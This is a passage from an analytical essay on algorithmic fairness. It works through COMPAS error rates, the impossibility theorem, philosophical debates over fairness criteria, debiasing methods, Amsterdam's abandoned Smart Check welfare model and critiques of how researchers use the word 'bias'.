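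The identity also helps assess an error in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the two-year dataset inflated the share of defendants who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because ProPublica calculated them separately for people who were and were not rearrested. But it lowers the predictive value. If the overall error rates stay the same, the identity implies that about 52% of flagged defendants reoffended, not the 61% ProPublica reported. The correction makes COMPAS look less useful but doesn't change ProPublica's main finding.

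### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without needing a cut-off. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, people without the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with the outcome. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason fits in a few lines. Let *m₁* be the average score of people with the outcome and *m₀* the average score of people without it, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, so for each group:

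*p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀*

This rearranges to *p(1 − m₁) = (1 − p)m₀*. If *m₁* is below 1, then *p/(1 − p) = m₀/(1 − m₁)*. The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If *m₁* is exactly 1, then *m₀* must be 0, and the system predicts every case correctly and with certainty.

The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so judges who estimated risks by hand would face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can approximately hold only when the situation is close to one of the two exceptions.

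Researchers had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s while trying to define fairness for educational and employment tests, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts. The paper shows that when base rates differ and a score is useful but imperfect, at most one of three things can be the same in both groups: the distribution of scores, the distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, or the meaning of each score.

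Their main theorem is broader and holds even when base rates are equal. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. If the groups' data differ in any way, a system will always violate some criterion of this kind, however many others it satisfies. For example, two groups of loan applicants might have the same average income even though one contains many more very poor people, and comparing only the averages would not reveal this difference.

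Passing a finite list of tests therefore can't certify a system as fair. But the theorem counts every difference between the groups as a violation of some criterion, and many differences are unfair to nobody. If one group's surnames are longer on average, a criterion that compares surname length will fail, but nobody has a complaint unless the length affects a decision. Choosing which criteria matter takes a moral argument.

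### Does a fair algorithm have to pass these tests?

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that most of the group criteria are not requirements of fairness. If he is right, conflicts between them don't prevent an algorithm from being fair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores which room the person is in, and no algorithm could make better use of the information. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair.

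Suppose the first room has 80 coins that land heads 70% of the time and 20 that do so 20% of the time. The second room has 20 coins with a 60% chance of heads and 80 with a 10% chance. These are the average results:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| **Share predicted to land heads** | 80% | 20% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 56 / 80 = 70% | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 24 / 40 = 60% | 8 / 80 = 10% |
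| **False negative rate** | 4 / 60 = 7% | 8 / 20 = 40% |

The algorithm violates equal selection rates, equal predictive value and equalized odds, but it is calibrated in both rooms. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and accepts only calibration within groups as necessary for fairness. He argues that without it, the same score would have "different evidential import" for the two groups (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

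The example seems to show that a fair algorithm can have very unequal error rates, but it doesn't show that the inequality in Broward County was innocent. Nobody labels defendants with their true chance of reoffending, so a risk score depends on which facts its developers chose to use and on arrest records, which partly reflect where the police were looking. Defendants' risks also weren't assigned at random, as coins might be.

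Calibration also has problems as a test of fairness. The philosopher Lily Hu replies to Hedden that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups, such as Black and white defendants, but not for another. Only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for every group people belong to. For example, ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

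Calibration also doesn't guarantee fairness. In the example with two groups of 1,000, a developer could ignore differences between individuals and give everyone in the first group a score of 0.5 and everyone in the second a score of 0.2. Both scores would be calibrated, because each matches its group's reoffending rate. But a court that detained everyone scoring above 0.4 would detain the entire first group, including the 500 people who would not have reoffended.

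In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparisons of error rates. She argues that predictive value concerns what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness is mainly about how the official should act. An institution's choice of cut-off reflects how much weight it gives each kind of mistake, so Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If the ratio differs between groups, the institution may be counting one group's interests for less, but she treats the difference as a sign of unfairness that needs investigation, not as proof. The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King similarly take such a difference as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about both groups.

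In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. For white defendants it made 349 and 461, a ratio of about 0.76 to 1. The difference between these ratios calls for an explanation under Hellman's test.

The ratio between the two kinds of error can be equal across groups even when false positive rates differ. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the first group has 100 errors of each kind and the second has 40 of each kind, so the ratio is 1 to 1 in both, although the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. Ratios and predictive value can therefore both be equal across groups even when base rates differ. In the coin example, the ratio is 6 to 1 in the first room and 1 to 1 in the second, although the algorithm applied the same cut-off to everyone. Because an unequal ratio can arise without unequal concern, there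 is good reason to treat it only as a sign of unequal concern.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. On this view, a gap in accuracy that nobody could close does not make a model unfair, but auditors would have to look for better models as well as test the existing one.

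### Changing the decision

Hedden and Hellman disagree about how to judge an algorithm once a court has decided to use one. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks this question is too narrow. Green finds the conflict between the measures troubling only when an oppressed group has the predicted outcome more often and the institution also punishes people for the prediction.

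Green argues that improving the score is not enough, because even a perfect one would preserve the inequality. If COMPAS had predicted perfectly for the defendants in ProPublica's data, it would have passed every test of error rates and predictive value, but judges who followed it would still have detained 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Green attributes the difference in crime risk largely to past and present discrimination, so detaining people because of their risk would punish Black communities for conditions others imposed on them.

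Green proposes two kinds of reform. The first reduces the difference in base rates, for instance by widening access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which have reduced crime. The second makes a high score less harmful. Courts could stop detaining people for minor offences, as several jurisdictions have done without an increase in reoffending, or they could respond to high risk with practical support. Algorithms might help with either, for example by identifying people whose criminal records are eligible for expungement.

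This is less of an escape from the theorem than Green's title suggests. Equal base rates are one of the theorem's two exceptions, so the first reform would remove the conflict, but probably not for many years. The second reform lowers the stakes, but the theorem still applies, and the stakes don't always fall for everyone. If a court used COMPAS to allocate a limited number of places in a support programme, the people who lost most would be those it wrongly rated as low risk. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS gave that rating to 48% of the white defendants who were rearrested and 28% of the Black defendants who were.

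Green argues persuasively, however, that officials can do more than choose a cut-off. If they debate only which error rate to equalise, they have already accepted that high-risk defendants should go to jail.

Institutions that do use a score still need a way to choose between measures. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) describe a court choosing between three products. The first is fairly accurate but exaggerates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more errors for everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and as neutral as the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data. Bambauer and Zarsky complain that regulators demand accuracy, equality and privacy without ranking them, so a critic can always find some way in which a system is unfair. They would accept a system as "fair enough" if its developers had weighed the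 trade-offs deliberately and the law set no clear priority. That standard is realistic about what developers can achieve, but it leaves a lot to their judgement. Green would want the public to decide, including whether to use an algorithm at all.

### Near misses and small samples

The impossibility theorem applies to exact equality, but small violations may be tolerable. If the base rates in the worked example were 22% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would notice. In 2023 experiments, Bell and colleagues found that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria at once, especially with more accurate models.

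Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they prove that:

*imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(G = a | Y = 1) − P(G = a | Y = 0)]*

Imbalance is a weighted average of the gap in scores between people in different groups who have the same outcome. Miscalibration is a weighted average of the gap in outcomes between people who have the same score. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

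In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the mean squared error is about 0.118 if each person's score is the share of people with the same flag status, across both groups, who have the outcome. The first group makes up 71% of people with the outcome and 38% of people without it, a difference of 0.33, so the total is 0.118 × 0.33, or about 0.039. About 0.016 of this comes from the gap in false positive rates. The other 0.023 comes from a gap among unflagged people, of whom 20% in the first group have the outcome but only 5% in the second. The comparison of predictive values did not include this gap.

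A change that leaves the mean squared error the same can only move unfairness from one term to another, while a more accurate score reduces the total. Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness tools on the COMPAS data. The tools that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total rose because the predictions got worse. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so the total can be small even when there are two large injustices. Elzayn and Goldin also acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness that comes from faulty labels.

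Two other results relax the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes, and Elzayn and Goldin give an example with a continuous outcome in which an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ. The theorem also assumes that people don't change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that if they do, a designer can equalise both error rates and predictive value. That might suit a lender whose customers can act on its criteria, but it offers little to a defendant whose score depends on age and past arrests.

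All these calculations treat the measured rates as exact, but an audit can only estimate them from a sample. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises the usual practice of comparing a single number with a fixed limit. A common limit is the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

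Suppose an employer treats everyone alike and selects half of all applicants, but one group has only 20 members. By chance alone, the employer will select seven or fewer of them about 13% of the time, and the group will fail the rule. Suppose instead that two groups have 10,000 members each and selection rates of 50% and 45%. They pass the rule easily, although the gap is seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) and so is almost certainly not due to chance.

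The problem gets worse when auditors combine traits to examine groups such as older Black women, because each group becomes smaller. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of Ferrara's thesis, proposes a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian method for very small ones. For some groups, the data can reveal only the most extreme disparities, which Ferrara calls the "no-power zone". With 20 people and a selection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. An auditor who finds no significant disparity in such a group has learned very little, so they should not report that the system treats its members equally.

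In the COMPAS data, the gap of 21 percentage points in false positive rates is about 13 times its standard error, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. The gap of 4 points in predictive value is just under twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance or to a small real difference in how reliable the score was for each race.

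## How debiasing works, and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

An institution can try to reduce a measured disparity by changing the data a model is trained on, how it is trained, or the decisions people make from its scores. These methods are all called debiasing, but each reduces only the measure of bias that the developers chose. Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam tried to debias a model for screening welfare applications. It spent heavily, took a lot of advice and let journalists examine the results, but eventually abandoned the attempt.

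### Weights, penalties and cut-offs

Reweighting, a method the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, leaves the records as they are but makes some of them count for more in training. Each person's weight depends on their group and their label:

*weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)*

The top line is the share of people who would have that combination if group and label were unrelated. The bottom line is the share who actually have it. In an example from *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), half the people in a dataset are women and 60% of everyone has been promoted. If sex made no difference, promoted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the total. They make up only 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The other weights follow from the same figures:

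| | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women, promoted** | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| **Women, not promoted** | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| **Men, promoted** | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| **Men, not promoted** | 20% | 10% | 2 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each sex has been promoted, so a model is less likely to treat signs of being a woman as evidence against promotion. This example uses four weights, and the number doubles with each additional two-valued trait, according to *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025). *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, advises developers to check that a reweighted model is stable and says that the weights make the process less transparent.

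Developers can also change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises error, and a constrained version adds a penalty for disparity:

*minimise: error + λ × disparity*

Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 12 percentage points between groups, and another has an error rate of 11% and a gap of 2 points. Training picks the model with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.106 and 0.111, so it picks the first model. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.124 and 0.114, so it picks the second. Whoever chooses λ decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) also describes adversarial learning and fitting a model under a fixed fairness constraint. In a typical adversarial set-up, a second model predicts people's group from the first model's output, and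 training penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct.

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. A lender that refuses 30% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 15% in another can relax the cut-off for the first group until the two rates match. This works even with software the lender cannot retrain. But two people with the same score may then get different decisions because of their group, which in the United States could count as disparate treatment.

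Developers normally need to know who belongs to which group to use any of these methods. Reweighting and penalties require this only for past cases, and the finished model doesn't have to use the trait. Separate cut-offs require it for every new applicant.

### Who pays for equality

Reweighting pushes a model towards equal selection rates, even when the people using it want equal error rates. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated reweighting when two groups truly have different rates of a medical condition and the records are correct. In one set-up, one group makes up a fifth of the population and 13.5% of its members have the condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people each and trained models with and without the weights.

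For logistic regression, a standard statistical model, they give a formula for the effect. Reweighting moves the log-odds of everyone in group *g* by about:

*logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g)*, where *logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))*

The overall rate here is 10.7%, close to the larger group's rate because that group has more weight in the average. The smaller group therefore shifts more, by −0.26 compared with about +0.08 for the larger group. With that shift, a patient in the smaller group whose true risk is 55% gets a score of about 48%, below a cut-off of 50%.

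After reweighting, the share of cases the model missed in the smaller group rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The gap in miss rates between the groups shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from the smaller group doing worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so anyone who checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought the correction had worked.

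In another set-up, where the smaller group had the lower rate, reweighting cut that group's miss rate by 11 points. Ionescu and colleagues also point out that some groups' cases go unrecorded. For example, women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression. Reweighting may then correct a real error. It makes most sense when the recorded difference between groups is wrong, but developers often don't know whether it is.

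*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for equality that comes from making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Its example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white ones. Suppose that 100 people in each group will develop cancer, and the software flags 70 of the Black patients and 90 of the white patients. The hospital lowers the cut-off for Black patients until the software flags 80 of the 100, but decides that lowering it further would send too many healthy people for scans. It can still close the gap by raising the cut-off for white patients until the software flags only 80 of them too. This satisfies the fairness measure, but the software now misses ten more white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient benefits from this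 change.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A rule that requires equal detection rates is satisfied whether both groups' rates are 90%, 80% or zero, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that obeys the rule. Changing decisions on borderline cases reduces accuracy the least. If the software flags a patient with a 48% risk whom it would otherwise have passed over, the expected number of errors rises by only 0.04 (from 0.48 to 0.52). Flagging a patient with a 20% risk adds 0.6 (from 0.2 to 0.8). So flagging more borderline patients in the worse-off group and fewer in the other loses less accuracy than continuing to flag less and less likely cases in the worse-off group.

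Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, using Fairlearn to constrain training and IBM's AI Fairness 360 to reweight the data. Both narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering results for the group that had been doing better. Standard reports didn't show this because they give the size of the gap, not each group's rate. When a model can't infer which group each person belongs to, the outcome is even less predictable, and the model may reach equality by performing worse for everyone. Mittelstadt's paper cites work by Zietlow and colleagues in which most of the fairness methods for image software had this effect.

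If a programme has only 100 places, a fairer allocation has to take places from some people to give them to others. Levelling down is much harder to defend in cancer screening, where missing an extra case in one group helps nobody in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. If the hospital required the software to detect at least 85% of future cancers in each group, it would have to accept more unnecessary scans for Black patients, but it would have no reason to miss more cancers in white patients.

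Correcting for one trait can also hide a problem in a combination of traits. A system that wrongly flags 20% of migrants and 20% of everyone else looks equal, but it may wrongly flag 30% of migrant women and 10% of migrant men. Five yes-or-no traits make 32 subgroups, and few institutions have enough cases to check them all.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In 2019, the public learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment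 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is their joint account, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) explains the data analysis.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or turn up at their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection, since people who receive benefits by mistake may have to repay them.

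Smart Check could not reject anyone. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes and other likely proxies. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

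The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 50% of the training cases but only 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, and the two groups were otherwise alike, an applicant scoring at the 0.56 cut-off would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation.

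### Choosing a measure

The city chose to equalise what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the applicant, so no group should carry more than its share of them. Other measures gave quite different impressions of the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
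|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure)** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was worse for Dutch applicants because a larger share of its flags on them were wrong. The city rejected that measure as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

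The city's preferred measure also has a weakness. It equals the false positive rate in the third row multiplied by the share of the group that needed no investigation. That share, found by dividing the second row by the third, was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were about 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, but the difference on the city's measure was only about 30%, partly because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled as needing no investigation. If past investigators were too quick to find fault with foreigners, the labels would hide some of the errors the city wanted to count.

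### The first model and its correction

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, showed that Smart Check was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. That same month the city published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which says that bias often comes from a model's use of sensitive information such as age or gender, though Smart Check used neither.

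The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which institutions rarely do before automating. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among people labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite among people labelled as not worth investigating. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western nationals, and in internal tests it seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

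The city did not try to correct other disparities. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. The impossibility results rule out only exact equality on every measure at once, though Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

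### How certain was the reversal?

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at picking out the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

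The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low for a population in which a far smaller share of people had done anything wrong than in the training data. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the cut-off.

The reversal is uncertain because neither published account gives the number of men and women in the pilot or a margin of error. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were men and half were women, and that Smart Check wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirty. Lighthouse describes the difference by nationality as substantial but gives no figure in its text.

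Overcorrection might explain the change for nationality, but it doesn't explain the change between men and women well, because the city hadn't reweighted by gender. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022, or investigators may have judged live cases differently from test cases. When the city reran its analysis for the journalists, it also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those it had published. The joint investigation describes a human reviewing each application alongside Smart Check during the pilot, while Lighthouse's methodology describes the model as fully replacing the old screening, so it is unclear how well anyone could compare the model with caseworkers.

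So the pilot is stronger evidence that Smart Check flagged too many people than that it had a lasting bias against women. But the city wanted good reason to believe that the model treated people equally, and no longer had one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating".

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

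### A bad idea, or a better one than caseworkers?

The city's Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check well before the pilot. After first hearing about the plan in autumn 2021, its members persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so checking everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate". The city might have answered that Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. The Council wrote the letter two months before the first bias results, so its objections did not depend on them.

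Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought the project had faults that no adjustment could fix. He warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. He also doubted that a government may legitimately use records of past behaviour to predict what people will do. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

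De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, objected that stopping was also a choice, because applications went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Like the model in the pilot, those caseworkers had erred against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an outside consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

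Berkers is right that the city can't call the old process fair just because it is old. But that is at least as much a reason to correct the caseworkers as to bring back Smart Check. It also doesn't answer the Council's objection. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, about the caseworkers' bias, she replied that the Council had always said the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the distrust they felt from officials.

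### Correcting software that someone else controls

Amsterdam owned its model and could retrain it. Institutions that buy their software often see only the scores, so they have to make any corrections after the model has produced them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such corrections on an early warning system, which predicts which college students will not finish their programmes so that advisers can offer help.

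The researchers used records of 168,550 first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. They had no access to the college's commercial model, so they trained a replica of the same general type. The corrections could not alter this replica, but they could use its scores, students' groups and past outcomes, and in one case the college's own data on students. The researchers tested the corrections on 42,138 students whose records they had held back. The system flags students for help, so the harmful error is missing a student who is struggling.

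Before any correction, the replica predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. Here is how three of the methods changed that:

| | Predicted to succeed: domestic | Predicted to succeed: international | Struggling students missed: domestic | Struggling students missed: international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| **Reject option** | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
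| **Bias mitigation** | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| **Group-balanced conformal prediction** | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

The reject option method changes uncertain predictions in favour of a group marked as disadvantaged. The bias mitigation method estimates how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions accordingly. As the researchers had set them up, both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group but already had more favourable predictions, so both methods widened the gap. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students who went undetected rose by 21 percentage points.

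The researchers adapted group-balanced conformal prediction to give each group its own cut-off, so that about half of its members are predicted to succeed. This nearly equalised the rates, but it flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students, which defeats the purpose of a priority list.

McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the figures on an institution's dashboard while students' burdens stay the same or get worse. Their clearest case is a method called modification with bias scores, which was meant to make the system equally good at recognising successful women and successful men. It nearly closed a gap of 3.5 percentage points by predicting success for almost everyone. This levelled down on an error that the chosen measure did not count, raising the share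 of struggling women the system missed from 56% to 84% and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%.

Some of these failures came from how the researchers implemented the methods. When they marked the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged, the reject option method cut the gap between domestic and international students from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it missed more struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed nothing. The study covers one college and a replica, so its percentages aren't estimates for any commercial product. Its label is also crude because it counts students who transferred or left for lack of money as unsuccessful, along with those who failed. A college that can adjust only the scores can't change that definition.

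## The charge that "bias" is used too loosely

A debiasing tool reduces whatever its users have decided to call bias, so if their idea of bias is vague, the tool can precisely correct the wrong thing. Critics say researchers are often vague about what they mean by bias, and three surveys of the research partly support this criticism.

### What researchers mean by the word

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in software that processes written language. They left out papers about inductive bias and other non-social senses, so the confusion they report lies within the social meaning of the word. For example, researchers had used "racial bias" for all of these:

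- A model of word meanings placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words.
- Programs that rate the emotion in a sentence gave different ratings when the names changed.
- Filters for abusive language scored tweets in African American English as more offensive.

The filters could silence Black authors, while the other two findings are about how software handles text that mentions Black people. About 16% of the papers gave only a vague reason for studying bias, or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern. Thirty papers cited allocative harm as a reason, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some measured stereotypes in a model's word associations and suggested that these might affect résumé screening, but didn't test any screening. Blodgett and colleagues think stereotypes are harmful enough to study for their own sake.

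Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, conducted a far broader survey, using software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles. Their topic model treats each abstract as a mixture of topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together. They started with 39 topics, dropped 15 that changed from run to run and six that they judged incoherent or irrelevant, and kept 18. Only three are mainly about social and ethical questions. The most typical article in another topic is about correcting the "bias field" in MRI scans, which is uneven brightness, and elsewhere bias is a setting that engineers adjust on purpose.

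Jarrahi and colleagues want the field to agree on a more cohesive understanding of bias. But they searched for the word "bias", so they were bound to collect every sense of it. Someone who uses the word when correcting the brightness of a brain scan is unlikely to confuse anyone about discrimination. It is more telling that two of the researchers agreed only 75% of the time when judging whether each topic concerned bias at all.

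The third survey, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading AI publications and reports that 155 of them (82%) did not define bias. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because 94 of the 155 used a mathematical measure, and only the other 61 relied on examples, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is male. But even an exact measure can leave out the important part. One paper measured gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. This treats equal numbers as the ideal for every search and doesn't identify who is worse off when the numbers are unequal.

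Ghosh and Wilson also found that 151 of the papers (80%) studied gender. Race or ethnicity came next (57), followed by age (39), religion (36) and nationality (25). Of the gender papers, 138 considered only men and women. Researchers often explained that data with gender labels are easy to get, and some presented gender as an example that would carry over to other traits. Very few papers looked at caste, stuttering or minority dialects. Developers who say they have debiased a language model may therefore have checked only how it treats men and women.

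### "Every model has bias, so nothing can be done"

Loose use of "bias" does the most damage when the word changes meaning partway through an argument. Every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, an assumption that its data cannot supply. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) gives the example of a program that can fit only straight lines. If the true relationship is *y = x²*, the program will get it wrong however much data it has. For *x* from 0 to 4, the true values are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, but the best straight line, *y = 4x − 2*, gives −2, 2, 6, 10 and 14. A program that can also fit curves would get all five right, but it would still have an inductive bias, though a different one.

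Even if every model has some bias, a particular bias doesn't have to be in every model, just as everyone has a birthday but not on the same date. The makers of the hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs could not have built a model without assumptions, but they could change what it predicted, and doing so removed most of the disparity.

Other grounds for pessimism are more serious. Ghosh and Wilson think nobody can remove all bias from a language model, because people make choices at every stage of building one. Bridewell and colleagues add that if all the available data come from an unjust society, developers have to guess what data from a just one would look like. The impossibility theorem also rules out closing every gap at once when base rates differ. These arguments suggest that some bias will remain, but they don't justify leaving a specific bias uncorrected.

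One can test such a claim by naming the error or harm and asking whether another target, model or cut-off would reduce it, or whether the institution could do without the software. If people have looked hard and found nothing better, perhaps nothing can be done for now.

### "The mathematics is neutral, so the decision is unbiased"

Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, argued in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020) that algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias" were taking over decisions from biased humans. He accepted that data and data scientists can be biased, but wrote that learning algorithms are formulas that contain nothing about race or gender and can no more be racist than *y = ax + b* can. He concluded that "debiasing" means adding bias. For example, a credit-card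 company might reject better-qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of men and women.

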